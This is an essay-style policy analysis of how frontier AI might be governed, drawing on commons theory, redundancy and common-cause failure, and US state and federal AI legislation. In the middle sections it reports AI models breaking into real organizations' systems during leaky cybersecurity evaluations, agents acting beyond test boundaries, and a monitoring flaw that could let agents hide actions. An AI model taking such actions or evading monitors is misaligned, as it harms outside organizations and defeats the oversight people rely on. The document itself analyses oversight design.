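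Graduated sanctions work because people make small mistakes and everyone survives them. If a farmer takes water out of turn, his neighbors lose part of a harvest, and a small fine shows him that they noticed. For AI, penalties could escalate for the failures that might come before a disaster, such as a skipped test or a badly secured test environment. But if releasing a model might cause a catastrophe, someone needs to be able to stop the release beforehand. Penalties also need to be enforced. Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had graduated penalties for misusing their forests, but only the one that strictly enforced them managed its forest well.

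Villagers can also repair a bad rule after a poor season. People governing AI can use that kind of trial and error only for lesser failures, because a first catastrophic failure could be irreversible.

### Stern's changes for global dangers

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked how well the principles apply to global resources and to what he calls "common-pool hazards from emerging technologies". In his account, the local cases were manageable partly because they had tens to a few thousand users, who shared a culture and knew they were drawing on the resource. It also helped that most of the damage stayed within the group and that users could learn from experience within a lifetime.

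Global resources lack these advantages. Millions or billions of people cause climate change as a side effect of other activities, and much of the damage falls on other continents or later generations. Carbon dioxide keeps warming the climate for at least a thousand years, so there is "no second chance". There is also only one planet, so people can't compare outcomes across several.

Frontier AI has some of the features that help people protect a commons but lacks others. Its developers are as few as the users of a small fishery, and they know what they are building. But much of the harm could fall on people outside this group, the leading companies work under rival governments, and lessons from experience may come too late to prevent a catastrophe.

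Stern found the first principle meaningless for global commons, because nobody can draw a boundary around the climate. This is too pessimistic for AI as long as only a few companies can train the most capable models. He thought the second might apply and kept the other six, though he reworded several of them:

- The range of interested and affected parties should have a meaningful part in making the rules, since most users can't all take part.
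- Monitors should be independent and answer to everyone affected. Users have a reason to underreport what they do.
- Higher authorities should help lower ones make rules, by delegating power as needed and by supplying knowledge. Merely leaving them alone isn't enough.

Stern warned that local self-government can be counterproductive when a company or government can push its costs onto others, and that higher authorities may then have to restrict it. This concedes a lot to those who want a lead authority. Stern's version would also require embedded evaluators to answer to the public as well as the industry, whereas Ostrom's wording, with developers as the users, would allow them to answer to the industry alone.

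Stern also added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with broad public deliberation, plan for institutions to change, and involve several types of institution. He wanted more science partly because users who don't understand a resource are tempted to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true. Developers have the same temptation when nobody can measure how dangerous a model is. Stern kept graduated sanctions, but he acknowledged how hard it is to punish people when the parties to a conflict live in different countries or different centuries.

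### From villages to the ozone layer

Critics object that Ostrom's principles come from small, stable communities. In a 2003 article in Science, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern acknowledged that such communities have looked after resources for centuries when shielded from outside forces, but often fail when change is rapid. Frontier AI changes within months, and investors and rival governments put constant pressure on the companies that build it. Cox and colleagues did not analyze large systems and remained unsure whether the principles apply to them.

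One reply is that local and global commons pose the same underlying problem. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues this and adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation. Like villagers without a government, countries have no higher authority that can force them to cooperate.

*Governing large-scale social-ecological systems* (Fleischman, Ban and colleagues, 2014) compared five large cases: the ozone layer, the Rhine, the Great Barrier Reef, Indonesia's forests and Atlantic bluefin tuna. It found support for boundaries, monitoring, sanctions, suitable rules and ways to resolve conflicts. The tuna commission, for example, has largely failed because it couldn't enforce catch limits on its member countries.

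Fleischman and colleagues found no support for two of the principles, that users have the right to organize themselves and that monitors answer to users. The second finding is striking because that principle had the most support in the local cases. It makes sense if the users of a large resource are governments and industries that would prefer not to be watched, and it fits Stern's case for independent monitors. Fleischman and colleagues warn that five cases can suggest hypotheses but not test them.

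The Montreal Protocol on ozone is the most encouraging of the five. It took effect in 1989 after 21 countries ratified it, and by September 2009 every country had joined. Production of the chemicals it covers fell rapidly, and Epstein and colleagues expected ozone levels to return to normal toward the end of this century. They credit the small number of major producers, advances in science and the availability of substitutes. They also credit features that help small communities, such as rules that could change quickly as knowledge improved and industry experts who helped assess the substitutes. Epstein and colleagues caution against concluding too much from one case.

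Frontier AI also has few major producers, but it meets the other two conditions less well. Scientists could measure the damage to the ozone layer and explain its cause, whereas experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Refrigerators could run on other chemicals because the property that harmed ozone wasn't what made the old ones useful. With AI, customers are often paying for the same general ability that makes a model dangerous. Specialized systems could replace general ones for some purposes, but a company that hopes to automate most work would not regard them as a substitute.

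Another advantage was that scientists could test the air directly, without a producer's permission. In 2018, they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again. Evaluators have no comparable way to detect a dangerous model inside a company that won't let them in.

In a policy brief for United Nations University, Morse (2025) warns against copying a few famous institutions without checking whether governments have similar incentives in the new case. She cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as one model that people propose for AI. It would be easy to make the same mistake with the Montreal Protocol.

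### What would show that the principles transfer

Researchers can't repeat the 2010 review for frontier AI, because there are too few developers and waiting for a large sample of failures would be too dangerous. They could repeat it for other dangerous work, such as high-containment laboratories and chemical plants, where a few people create a risk that their neighbors share. If the principles transfer, sites whose monitors answer to the people at risk should have fewer leaks and near misses than similar sites whose monitors answer only to the owner. Researchers would need to follow the same sites over time to avoid repeating the problem with the Indian forests.

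Developers could also allow a direct test by giving two teams of evaluators the same access to the same unreleased models. One team would report only to the company, and the other would report to both the company and a public body. Researchers would then count the serious problems that each team reported and the company fixed. To test graduated sanctions, they could check whether developers disclose more near misses where the penalty for a first minor breach is light. If neither arrangement made a difference over several years, that would be good evidence that Ostrom's findings don't carry over to AI.

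Even good results would mostly concern small failures. They would be evidence about catastrophes only if the same weaknesses, such as poor containment or unreported warnings, lead to both.

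## Do overlapping safeguards fail independently?

The political scientist Martin Landau defended redundancy in government in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He describes being on a plane that made an emergency landing after a rudder problem. The pilot later explained that he had used other parts of the aircraft to compensate. Landau argued that a government whose agencies all make mistakes can be reliable in the same way if another agency can do the job when one fails.

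Suppose an evaluator misses 10 percent of dangerous models. If three such evaluators check every model and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss a dangerous model only 0.1 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). Three mediocre evaluators can therefore do the job of a nearly perfect one, but only if they fail independently.

### One cause, several failures

Evaluators who share a weakness can all miss a danger for the same reason. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and since the 1970s they have estimated its effect on nuclear plants with the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a fraction β of each safeguard's failures have a cause that defeats every safeguard at once, and that the rest are independent. If each of n safeguards fails with probability p, the chance that they all fail together is approximately:

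βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The term βp covers shared failures, and the rest of the formula covers cases where every safeguard fails separately. If three evaluators each miss 10 percent of dangers and a fifth of their misses have a shared cause, all three will miss the same danger about 2 percent of the time (0.02 + 0.08³), twenty times as often as independent evaluators would.

Hiring more evaluators barely helps. A fourth would lower the rate from 2.05 percent to 2.004 percent, and even a hundred could not bring it below 2 percent. Halving β would lower it to about 1.1 percent with the original three. A government that can afford a fourth evaluator might therefore do better to spend the money making its existing three less alike. The model is crude, since a real weakness might affect only two of the three evaluators, and nobody has measured β for AI oversight.

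A backup on the space shuttle Challenger failed in this way. Each joint in its booster rockets had two rubber rings to hold in hot gas, so that one could seal the joint if the other did not. On the morning of the launch in January 1986, the cold had stiffened both rings. Gas escaped, and all seven astronauts died. A presidential commission later found that NASA had stopped classifying the joint as redundant in 1982. Yet the night before the launch, the boosters' manufacturer assured NASA in writing that the second ring would seal if the first did not.

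### One approval or all of them

Redundancy also depends on what each body is allowed to decide. The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared two permission structures in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). In what they call a polyarchy, a project can go ahead if any one reviewer approves it. In a hierarchy, every reviewer has to approve. (Their hierarchy is a series of vetoes, so it can exist without a single lead authority.)

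Suppose that five bodies review AI systems and each independently passes 10 percent of the unsafe ones by mistake. If any one approval is enough, 41 percent of unsafe systems get through, compared with 0.001 percent if all five must approve. But if each body also wrongly blocks 10 percent of safe systems, only 59 percent of the safe ones will get all five approvals. Sah and Stiglitz analyzed committees, which can require a number in between, such as three approvals out of five.

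| Approvals needed | Unsafe systems passed, independent errors | Unsafe systems passed, a fifth of misses shared | Safe systems passed, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | about 35% | more than 99.9% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | about 2.4% | 99% |
| All five | 0.001% | about 2% | 59% |

Common-cause failure greatly weakens the case for requiring unanimity. If errors are independent, requiring all five approvals is more than 800 times safer than requiring three. If a fifth of the misses are shared, unanimity is only slightly safer, and it still blocks about 40 percent of safe systems. Someone who thinks the unsafe systems could kill millions might accept blocking that many safe ones, but would get much less protection in return than they would expect if they assumed independent errors.

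For a danger that crosses borders, the world as a whole is closer to a polyarchy, because a developer turned away by one market can release its model in another. Each additional authority that can approve a system on its own makes it more likely that an unsafe one gets through. With twenty such authorities acting independently, an unsafe system would pass 88 percent of the time. Supporters of polycentric governance therefore need some authorities to hold a veto that applies beyond their own territory, or need the authorities to agree not to undercut one another.

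A veto is also of little use if the person who holds it depends on others for information. In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), the political scientist C. F. Larry Heimann extended Landau's theory to cover both launching an unsafe shuttle and holding back a safe one. Adding vetoes to prevent bad launches also delays more good ones, and NASA was under pressure to fly often and cheaply. NASA reviewed each launch at several levels. Before Challenger's launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer objected to launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them, and the NASA managers who heard the objection didn't pass it on to the officials with the final say. Those officials could have stopped the launch, but they knew only what the lower levels had told them.

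### Relying on the other checks

The formulas assume that a safeguard works equally well whether or not it has a backup, but people may work less hard when they know there is one. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models agencies that choose how much effort to make. An agency that cares about the result may do less if it expects another agency to achieve the same result, and if several agencies reason this way, they can do worse together than one would alone. In the model, redundancy is more useful when the agencies don't share the goals of the government they work for. This is a problem for AI safety, where many evaluators do want the same thing. If three evaluators each reduce their effort so much that they miss half of all dangers, and their misses are independent, they will jointly miss 12.5 percent, which is worse than one careful evaluator who misses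 10 percent.

After the September 11 attacks, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure. More guards might shirk, expecting their colleagues to notice an intruder. Managers who feel well protected might take bigger risks, much as the makers of the space shuttle's boosters did when they relied on a second O-ring. A new guard might also help steal nuclear material. If 1 percent of guards would do so, a site with ten guards has almost a 10 percent chance of employing at least one of them.

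*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) agrees that guards affect one another's performance, and extends the point to almost any decision about how many people to assign to safety-critical work. *Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) replies that redundancy as Sagan discussed it has little relevance to nuclear security, and that planners should start by assessing the risks. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) uses a computer simulation to test the effect of adding guards to a generic security system. Common-cause failures could make additional guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. According to the conference version, overconfidence did not make the system backfire. The simulation shows what follows from Sagan's assumptions, but it provides no evidence of how often real guards behave this way.

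Outside AI evaluators pose a risk similar to that of Sagan's guards, because each organization with access to an unreleased model is one more place from which someone could steal it.

### One contractor, four developers

Irregular, an Israeli security company, tests models for several developers before release. Some of its tests measure how well a model can break into a fictional target's systems on a simulated network. In 2026, Irregular ran tests that were supposed to be closed off from the internet but weren't, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' systems.

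Of Anthropic's four incidents, the first three it disclosed all involved Irregular, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) confirms. Rosenbacke and colleagues don't name the company that ran the test environment in the fourth.

Several companies had a chance to notice the problem. The earliest of Anthropic's cases date from April, and Google's three happened in May. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until late July, although both could have reviewed their records more thoroughly. Two of the organizations whose systems Claude entered had not noticed either. (Anthropic had not yet been able to reach the third.)

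On 23 July, Anthropic began a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure. It found the first three incidents by the following day and told Irregular on 27 July. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular notified OpenAI on 29 July and also told it about related incidents at other developers. Several companies had been involved for months without finding the fault, but it took about a day to find once one of them looked properly.

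Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why the fault was hard to spot. Incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Records of a hacking test are normally full of suspicious activity, so an ordinary alarm would go off constantly. Irregular typically had only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. A second team reading the same records under the same deadline would have faced the same difficulties, so its mistakes would not have been independent of the first team's.

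The developers and Irregular may also have relied on each other too much. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the two sides had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, so it was unclear how each expected the tests to run. Each side can then easily assume that the other has checked the connection. That would fit Ting's theory, but nobody has shown that either side deliberately did less because of the other.

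Irregular argues that the developers' disclosures all concern the same underlying issue and are "not materially separate incidents". Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disagreed, telling the cybersecurity news site The Record, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." Woodward is right. Anthropic reports that its first three incidents came from three different fictional scenarios. But engineers call several incidents with one root cause a common-cause failure, and that is a worse problem for redundancy than four unrelated accidents would be.

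The shared cause also affects what people should conclude about AI models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, points out that if four companies had separately lost control of their models, that would be evidence about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is mostly evidence about a supplier. Counting the four announcements as four independent warnings would therefore overstate the evidence.

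The companies disclosed their cases one at a time, from Anthropic on 30 July to Google on 18 September. Meta's came on 5 August, when Irregular called it the "exact same" issue that Anthropic had disclosed, according to *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026). Two days later, Irregular declined to say whether any other clients were affected, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026). Irregular says it timed its own report to follow its customers' statements. For several weeks, a regulator relying on public information therefore couldn't have known how many of the developers it oversaw had the same problem.

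A shared contractor has the advantage of being able to fix a fault for all its customers at once. Lahav said the repair was simple and took less than a day. The incidents don't show that Irregular misjudged how dangerous any model was, because the failure was in the containment of its tests. But a faulty method of measuring danger can reach four developers through one contractor, just as a faulty setup can.

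Britain's AI Security Institute, which runs its own tests, had a separate accident that summer. It had deliberately given AI agents internet access, and some of them acted against real people and systems outside the test. The test began on 25 July, according to OpenAI, and the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July. Its staff contained the activity within about an hour. This is some evidence that a separate institution with its own monitoring adds protection, although one case is not enough to compare the institute with Irregular.

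However, the British accident was not entirely independent of the others. The institute had not told its agents exactly how they could use the internet, and Anthropic's instructions did not limit where Claude could look for its target. Both organizations had trusted models to stay within boundaries that nobody had fully specified. By October, the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and resumed most of its testing, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

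### Shared access, money and tests

Evaluators can work for different organizations and still depend on the same company for what they see. In July and August 2026, two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They found several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. But The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that both researchers worked under the same terms, using OpenAI's devices and with an escort on site. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the nonprofits agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the nonprofits could not independently disclose what it had removed. If OpenAI had withheld something important, a second evaluator on those terms would have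 missed it too.

METR also investigated the Hugging Face incident, again with Redwood, and is now examining Anthropic's incidents. METR may well be the best choice for each investigation, but a blind spot in its methods would affect what the public learns about both companies.

Money can create a similar dependence. Anthropic has named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

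Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow a stricter standard from NASA, which has a separate team check software that astronauts' lives depend on. The team is technically independent and has its own managers and budget. They also want a common fund to pay AI evaluators, but this would make every evaluator dependent on whoever runs the fund. If its administrators favored one method of testing, or were slow to pay for research on a new danger, all the evaluators could miss the same thing. Several smaller funds with different administrators would reduce this risk but would duplicate some paperwork.

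Shared tests are probably the most common reason safeguards fail together, because evaluators often use the same public benchmarks. If a benchmark leaves out a dangerous skill, everyone who relies on it can miss that skill. Evaluators can also miss the same things when they use AI tools to read records that are too long for people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two evaluators might therefore overlook many of the same signs of danger even if they use different models.

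The number of authorities is thus a poor guide to how much protection they provide. Ten regulators who all rely on Irregular's tests have little more than one check among them. A single lead authority could have two real checks if it hired two teams and gave them different contractors, methods and data. But the same leaders would decide how to act on both teams' findings, so one bad decision could defeat both checks.

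### How to measure independence

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption of independence on software. They had 27 programmers at two universities separately write a program to the same specification, and ran each version on a million test cases. The versions were mostly reliable, but they failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict. Many of the programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult parts of the problem.

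A government could run a similar test on AI evaluators by planting problems in models or test environments without telling the evaluators where they are. Suppose it planted 200 problems and two evaluators each missed 20. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss about 2 of the same problems. If both missed 12 of the same problems, β would be about 0.6, and the second evaluator would add much less protection than its own record suggests.

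Some problems are hard for everyone, so even evaluators with nothing in common will miss some of the same ones. To find out whether a shared contractor, funder or benchmark causes additional shared misses, the government would have to give the same planted problems to pairs of evaluators who share it and pairs who don't. If both kinds of pairs shared equally many misses, replacing the contractor would achieve little, and the money would be better spent on new methods.

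Governments could require each evaluator to disclose who pays it, which contractors and benchmarks it uses, and who controls its access. Records of individual tests would also help. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a faulty setup months later could tell a customer which of its tests used that setup. If regulators could see such records, they could identify every developer affected by a fault without waiting for each one to announce it.

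Very low failure rates are hard to confirm. To be 95 percent confident that three evaluators jointly miss no more than one danger in a thousand, a government would need to plant about 3,000 problems and see at least one evaluator catch each of them. The problems would also have to be realistic. The government can only plant kinds of danger that somebody has already thought of, so the test could not reveal in advance that a danger nobody has imagined would get past all the evaluators.

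## Can jurisdictions learn by experiment when failure may be irreversible?

A government can plant test problems for its evaluators without endangering anyone, but it is harder to find out whether a safety law works, because people have to live under the law first. Supporters of polycentric governance expect governments to try different rules and copy those that succeed. This idea, known in the United States as "laboratories of democracy", goes back to Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 dissent from a Supreme Court decision striking down an Oklahoma law that required a license to sell ice. Brandeis thought one state should be free to try such things "without risk to the rest of the country". Ice licensing didn't endanger other states, but a state that lets a developer release a dangerous AI model puts every other state at risk too.

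### Why states may run the wrong experiments

The argument for learning by experiment has weaknesses even when a failed trial hurts nobody else. A governor whose experiment fails may lose the next election, while one who waits can copy other states' successes. Rose-Ackerman (1980), in *Risk Taking and Reelection*, showed how this free-riding makes politicians seeking reelection less willing to experiment.

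Callander and Harstad (2013), in *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, model two states that can each pay to try out a policy. Suppose a trial costs 0.3 and has an even chance of producing a benefit worth 1. A state on its own should go ahead, because it expects a benefit of 0.5. But if a neighbor with the same needs is already running a trial, a second one helps only when it succeeds and the neighbor's fails, which happens a quarter of the time. The second state expects a benefit of 0.25 from its own trial, so it waits. Yet both states could have used the result, so the second trial would have been worth 0.5 to them together, more than it costs.

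States can also discourage free-riding by choosing policies that don't suit their neighbors, who then have to run their own trials. In the model, this makes the trials too different, and both states would do better if each tried the policy it liked best. Callander and Harstad suggest that a central government can help by later imposing one policy on every state. Each state then has a reason to develop a policy that the center might choose. This can lead to more trials and more similar ones, though the center will sometimes make a state give up a policy that worked.

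Strumpf (2002) points out in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?* that a local government learns more from trying something new than from repeating its neighbor's trial. Free-riding can therefore sometimes encourage experiments.

Trials also teach people about politics. *The Perils of Experimentation* (Livermore, 2017) warns that politicians can learn to exploit their office and organized interest groups can learn to profit from their advantages. For example, a company that defeats an audit requirement in one state learns which arguments to use in the next. Livermore concludes that decentralization can produce too much socially harmful information.

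A trial can also be hard to end. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Why Policy Experiments Never End*, groups form on every side of a new policy and publicize evidence for their own position, so an evaluation turns into another round of bargaining.

### The value of waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible choices, such as whether to develop a wilderness. If a government waits, it can still develop the land next year, but it can't restore the wilderness after developing it. If the government expects to learn more in the meantime, keeping the choice open has a value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

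Suppose a lax AI rule brings benefits of 10 a year if it is safe. There is a 2 percent chance that it is unsafe, in which case it brings no benefits and causes a permanent loss of 1,000. A government can adopt the rule now for two years, or wait a year, find out whether it is safe, and adopt it only if it is:

- Adopt now: 0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 1,000 = −0.4
- Wait and learn: 0.98 × 10 = 9.8

Waiting can be better even when adopting the rule now has a positive expected value. If the permanent loss were 600, adopting the rule now would be worth 7.6, but waiting would still be worth 9.8. Adopting it immediately would be better only if the loss were below 490.

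*Learning Through Policy Variation* (Listokin, 2008) argues that a reversible policy with very uncertain results can be more attractive than a predictable one, because the government can keep it if it succeeds and repeal it if it fails.

Delay also causes losses, which may be permanent too. A country that holds back its developers for a year might lose a lead it never regains, or people might die for lack of a treatment that AI would have helped find. In the first example, adopting the rule now would be better if a year's delay added more than 10.2 to the expected loss.

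### Where the lesson comes from

Waiting to adopt a rule helps only if the government can learn whether the rule is safe before adopting it. If the only way to learn is to adopt it, a government that waits a year learns nothing and takes the same risk with one less year of benefits. Another state could try the rule first, but if the result is an engineered pandemic, the state that waited will suffer too.

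A single state also has too much reason to take the gamble. Suppose the state that adopts the lax rule keeps all the benefits, while fifty states share the loss of 1,000 equally, at 20 each. The adopting state expects to gain 19.2 over two years (0.98 × 20 − 0.02 × 20), but the country as a whole expects to lose 0.4. Sharing the harm can therefore lead to too many experiments, whereas free-riding on shared lessons leads to too few.

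A state may risk a catastrophe by trying out a rule and still learn little about whether the rule is safe, even if the trial goes well. Suppose the state starts with a 2 percent probability that the rule is unsafe, and an unsafe rule has a one in ten chance of causing a catastrophe in any given year. After a year without a catastrophe, the probability that the rule is unsafe falls only to about 1.8 percent.

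Governments therefore need evidence from elsewhere, such as closed tests, near misses and accidents in other dangerous industries. A regulator could also test a lax rule without adopting it, by keeping the strict rule in force, recording which models the lax one would have allowed, and checking whether further testing found dangers in any of them. This could show that the lax rule would have allowed an unsafe model without anyone having to release it. But this method can only detect dangers that the further testing can find, and closed tests can leak, as Irregular's did in 2026.

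### What the states have tried

The most ambitious state bill was California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a way to shut such a model down and an outside auditor to check their compliance. The bill would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he thought a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their 2025 report emphasized transparency.

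Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and protections for whistleblowers, but dropped the shutdown requirement, the audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Large developers must publish and follow a safety plan, and developers usually have 15 days to report a serious incident.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also banned unreasonably risky releases, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and will have its own office to oversee developers. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires independent audits of large developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office lists the three state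 laws as closely related.

Utah's HB 286 borrowed heavily from California. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, placed the heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, and gave large developers 15 days to report incidents. It also added a child protection plan for popular chatbots that minors might use. The bill failed in the state Senate, but its author, Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

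Colorado's 2024 AI Act mainly addressed discrimination in decisions about things like jobs and loans. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court. Before any ruling, the legislature replaced it with a law based on giving people notice, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, complained that the new version dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports. Because the original act had not yet taken effect, Colorado never tested how it would work.

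The other states were copying California's law before anyone had seen its effects. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, and Utah's legislature was considering HB 286 within weeks of that law taking effect. Legislators could see which provisions a governor would sign, which is closer to Livermore's political learning than to Brandeis's laboratory, although Newsom's experts had also given substantive reasons for starting with transparency.

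It is too early to expect official data on results. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until 2027, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Even with more data, it would be hard to compare states, because the same few developers sell the same models across the country. Anyone in Texas can also read a safety plan published to satisfy California, so Texas can't serve as a control group. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after California's SB 53 took effect, but that doesn't show that the law failed. The law mostly requires disclosure, and nobody knows what would have happened without it.

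Developers can still release a frontier model in any state without that state's approval, so the whole country is testing the lax policy, with no stricter state for comparison.

### The fight over preemption

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing many AI laws for ten years. The ban would have displaced laws meant to reduce bias, ensure accuracy or promote transparency, according to the New York Law Journal (2025). On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. House Republicans tried to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill that December but failed. Semafor's *Debatable* quotes Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, arguing for a national minimum that states could exceed.

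On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws and denying some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, objected that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. But the White House could still pressure state legislators. On 12 February 2026, it wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. No one on a House committee voted against the bill, but it died in the Senate. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 percent of the vote.

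On 1 July, the FTC voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to displace state law.

A 4 June discussion draft by Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years but let states regulate how people use AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs an AI policy group, as saying that the draft would turn the current floor into "a federal ceiling". A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also opposed the three-year block.

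The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July, is narrower. It would stop states from adding obligations for developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for people who use AI, protections for minors or states' purchasing rules.

In return, the bill offers some safeguards that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act lack. Large developers would need an annual independent audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessments, with access to unredacted records. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), as published by Trahan's office, would also let the commerce secretary suspend development, release or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". An initial order could last up to 45 days and a final order 90 days, with renewals if the secretary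 finds the danger remains. This would give the federal government clear authority to stop a dangerous model, which it now lacks, but states would lose some of their power to respond if the secretary did nothing.

There could also be a gap between the old state rules and the new federal ones. The largest developers would have up to a year to hire a verifier after the government licensed one with enough capacity. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit, praised the bill in a statement carried by Capitol Releases but asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready.

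On 19 November, after the Democrats' election victory, Trahan proposed changing the bill to floor preemption, which would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. She has not released the full text, and Obernolte has not signed on. Three days later, the National Governors Association called for the federal government to oversee national and international risks and for states to keep authority over AI uses in areas they already regulate, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

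Fiefia wants a similar division. At a panel covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he called the states "laboratories of democracy" but said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. He and Butler doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year. If they are right, displacing state laws now would leave developers with fewer binding rules on those catastrophic risks.

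Congress is already borrowing from the states, as the central government does in Callander and Harstad's tournament. The FRONTIER Act uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and its idea of published safety plans. But the central government in the tournament chooses after it sees which experiments worked, while Congress might choose with no more evidence than California's first summary of incidents.

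### Which rules can states safely test?

A state can safely test a rule if most of the harm from a bad choice stays within the state and lawmakers can correct the choice before the damage becomes too great.

| Rule | What states could compare | If a state chooses badly | Safe to vary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours or 15 days | Officials get late or inaccurate reports | Yes, with a national maximum |
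| Whistleblower protection | Rewards, or a right to sue | Fewer employees come forward, or more make weak claims | Mostly |
| Choosing and paying auditors | Developer's choice or random assignment | Auditors miss problems | Yes, if another body also checks for the worst dangers |
| AI in hiring or lending | Notices or required tests | People lose jobs or loans unfairly, mostly in that state | Yes, though some victims can't recover what they lost |
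| Security of model files | Strict or basic protection | Thieves copy a model that nobody can recall | Only above a strict minimum |
| Releasing a model that could help make a biological weapon | More or less testing beforehand | People far outside the state may die | Only above a strict minimum |

The rules that states have adopted for frontier developers mostly belong in the first few rows. Regulators could learn from a difference between New York's reporting deadline and California's. If developers in New York report sooner but have to correct many of their reports, a short first notice followed by a fuller account might work better. Researchers would have to count corrections as well as reports, because a rise in reports could mean either more accidents or more honest reporting.

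For the last two rows, floor preemption suits the problem better than a freeze. Under a federal floor, states can still demand too much testing, which they can usually correct later, but they can't demand too little. Strict rules can also do lasting harm, for example if developers leave a state for good, but that harm falls mostly on the state that chose the rules. The floor would also have to cover the decision to release a model. If it covered only disclosure, states could add stricter release rules, but a developer could avoid them by operating elsewhere.

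Under a floor, someone also has to decide which state laws are "more protective". New York's 72-hour deadline looks stricter than California's 15 days, but a law that made developers publish more detail about dangerous capabilities might help attackers as well as regulators. If Congress doesn't name an official to settle such questions, developers and states will have to argue them in court, and a developer may not know for years which rule it must follow.

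## Do many regulators resist industry capture or invite it?

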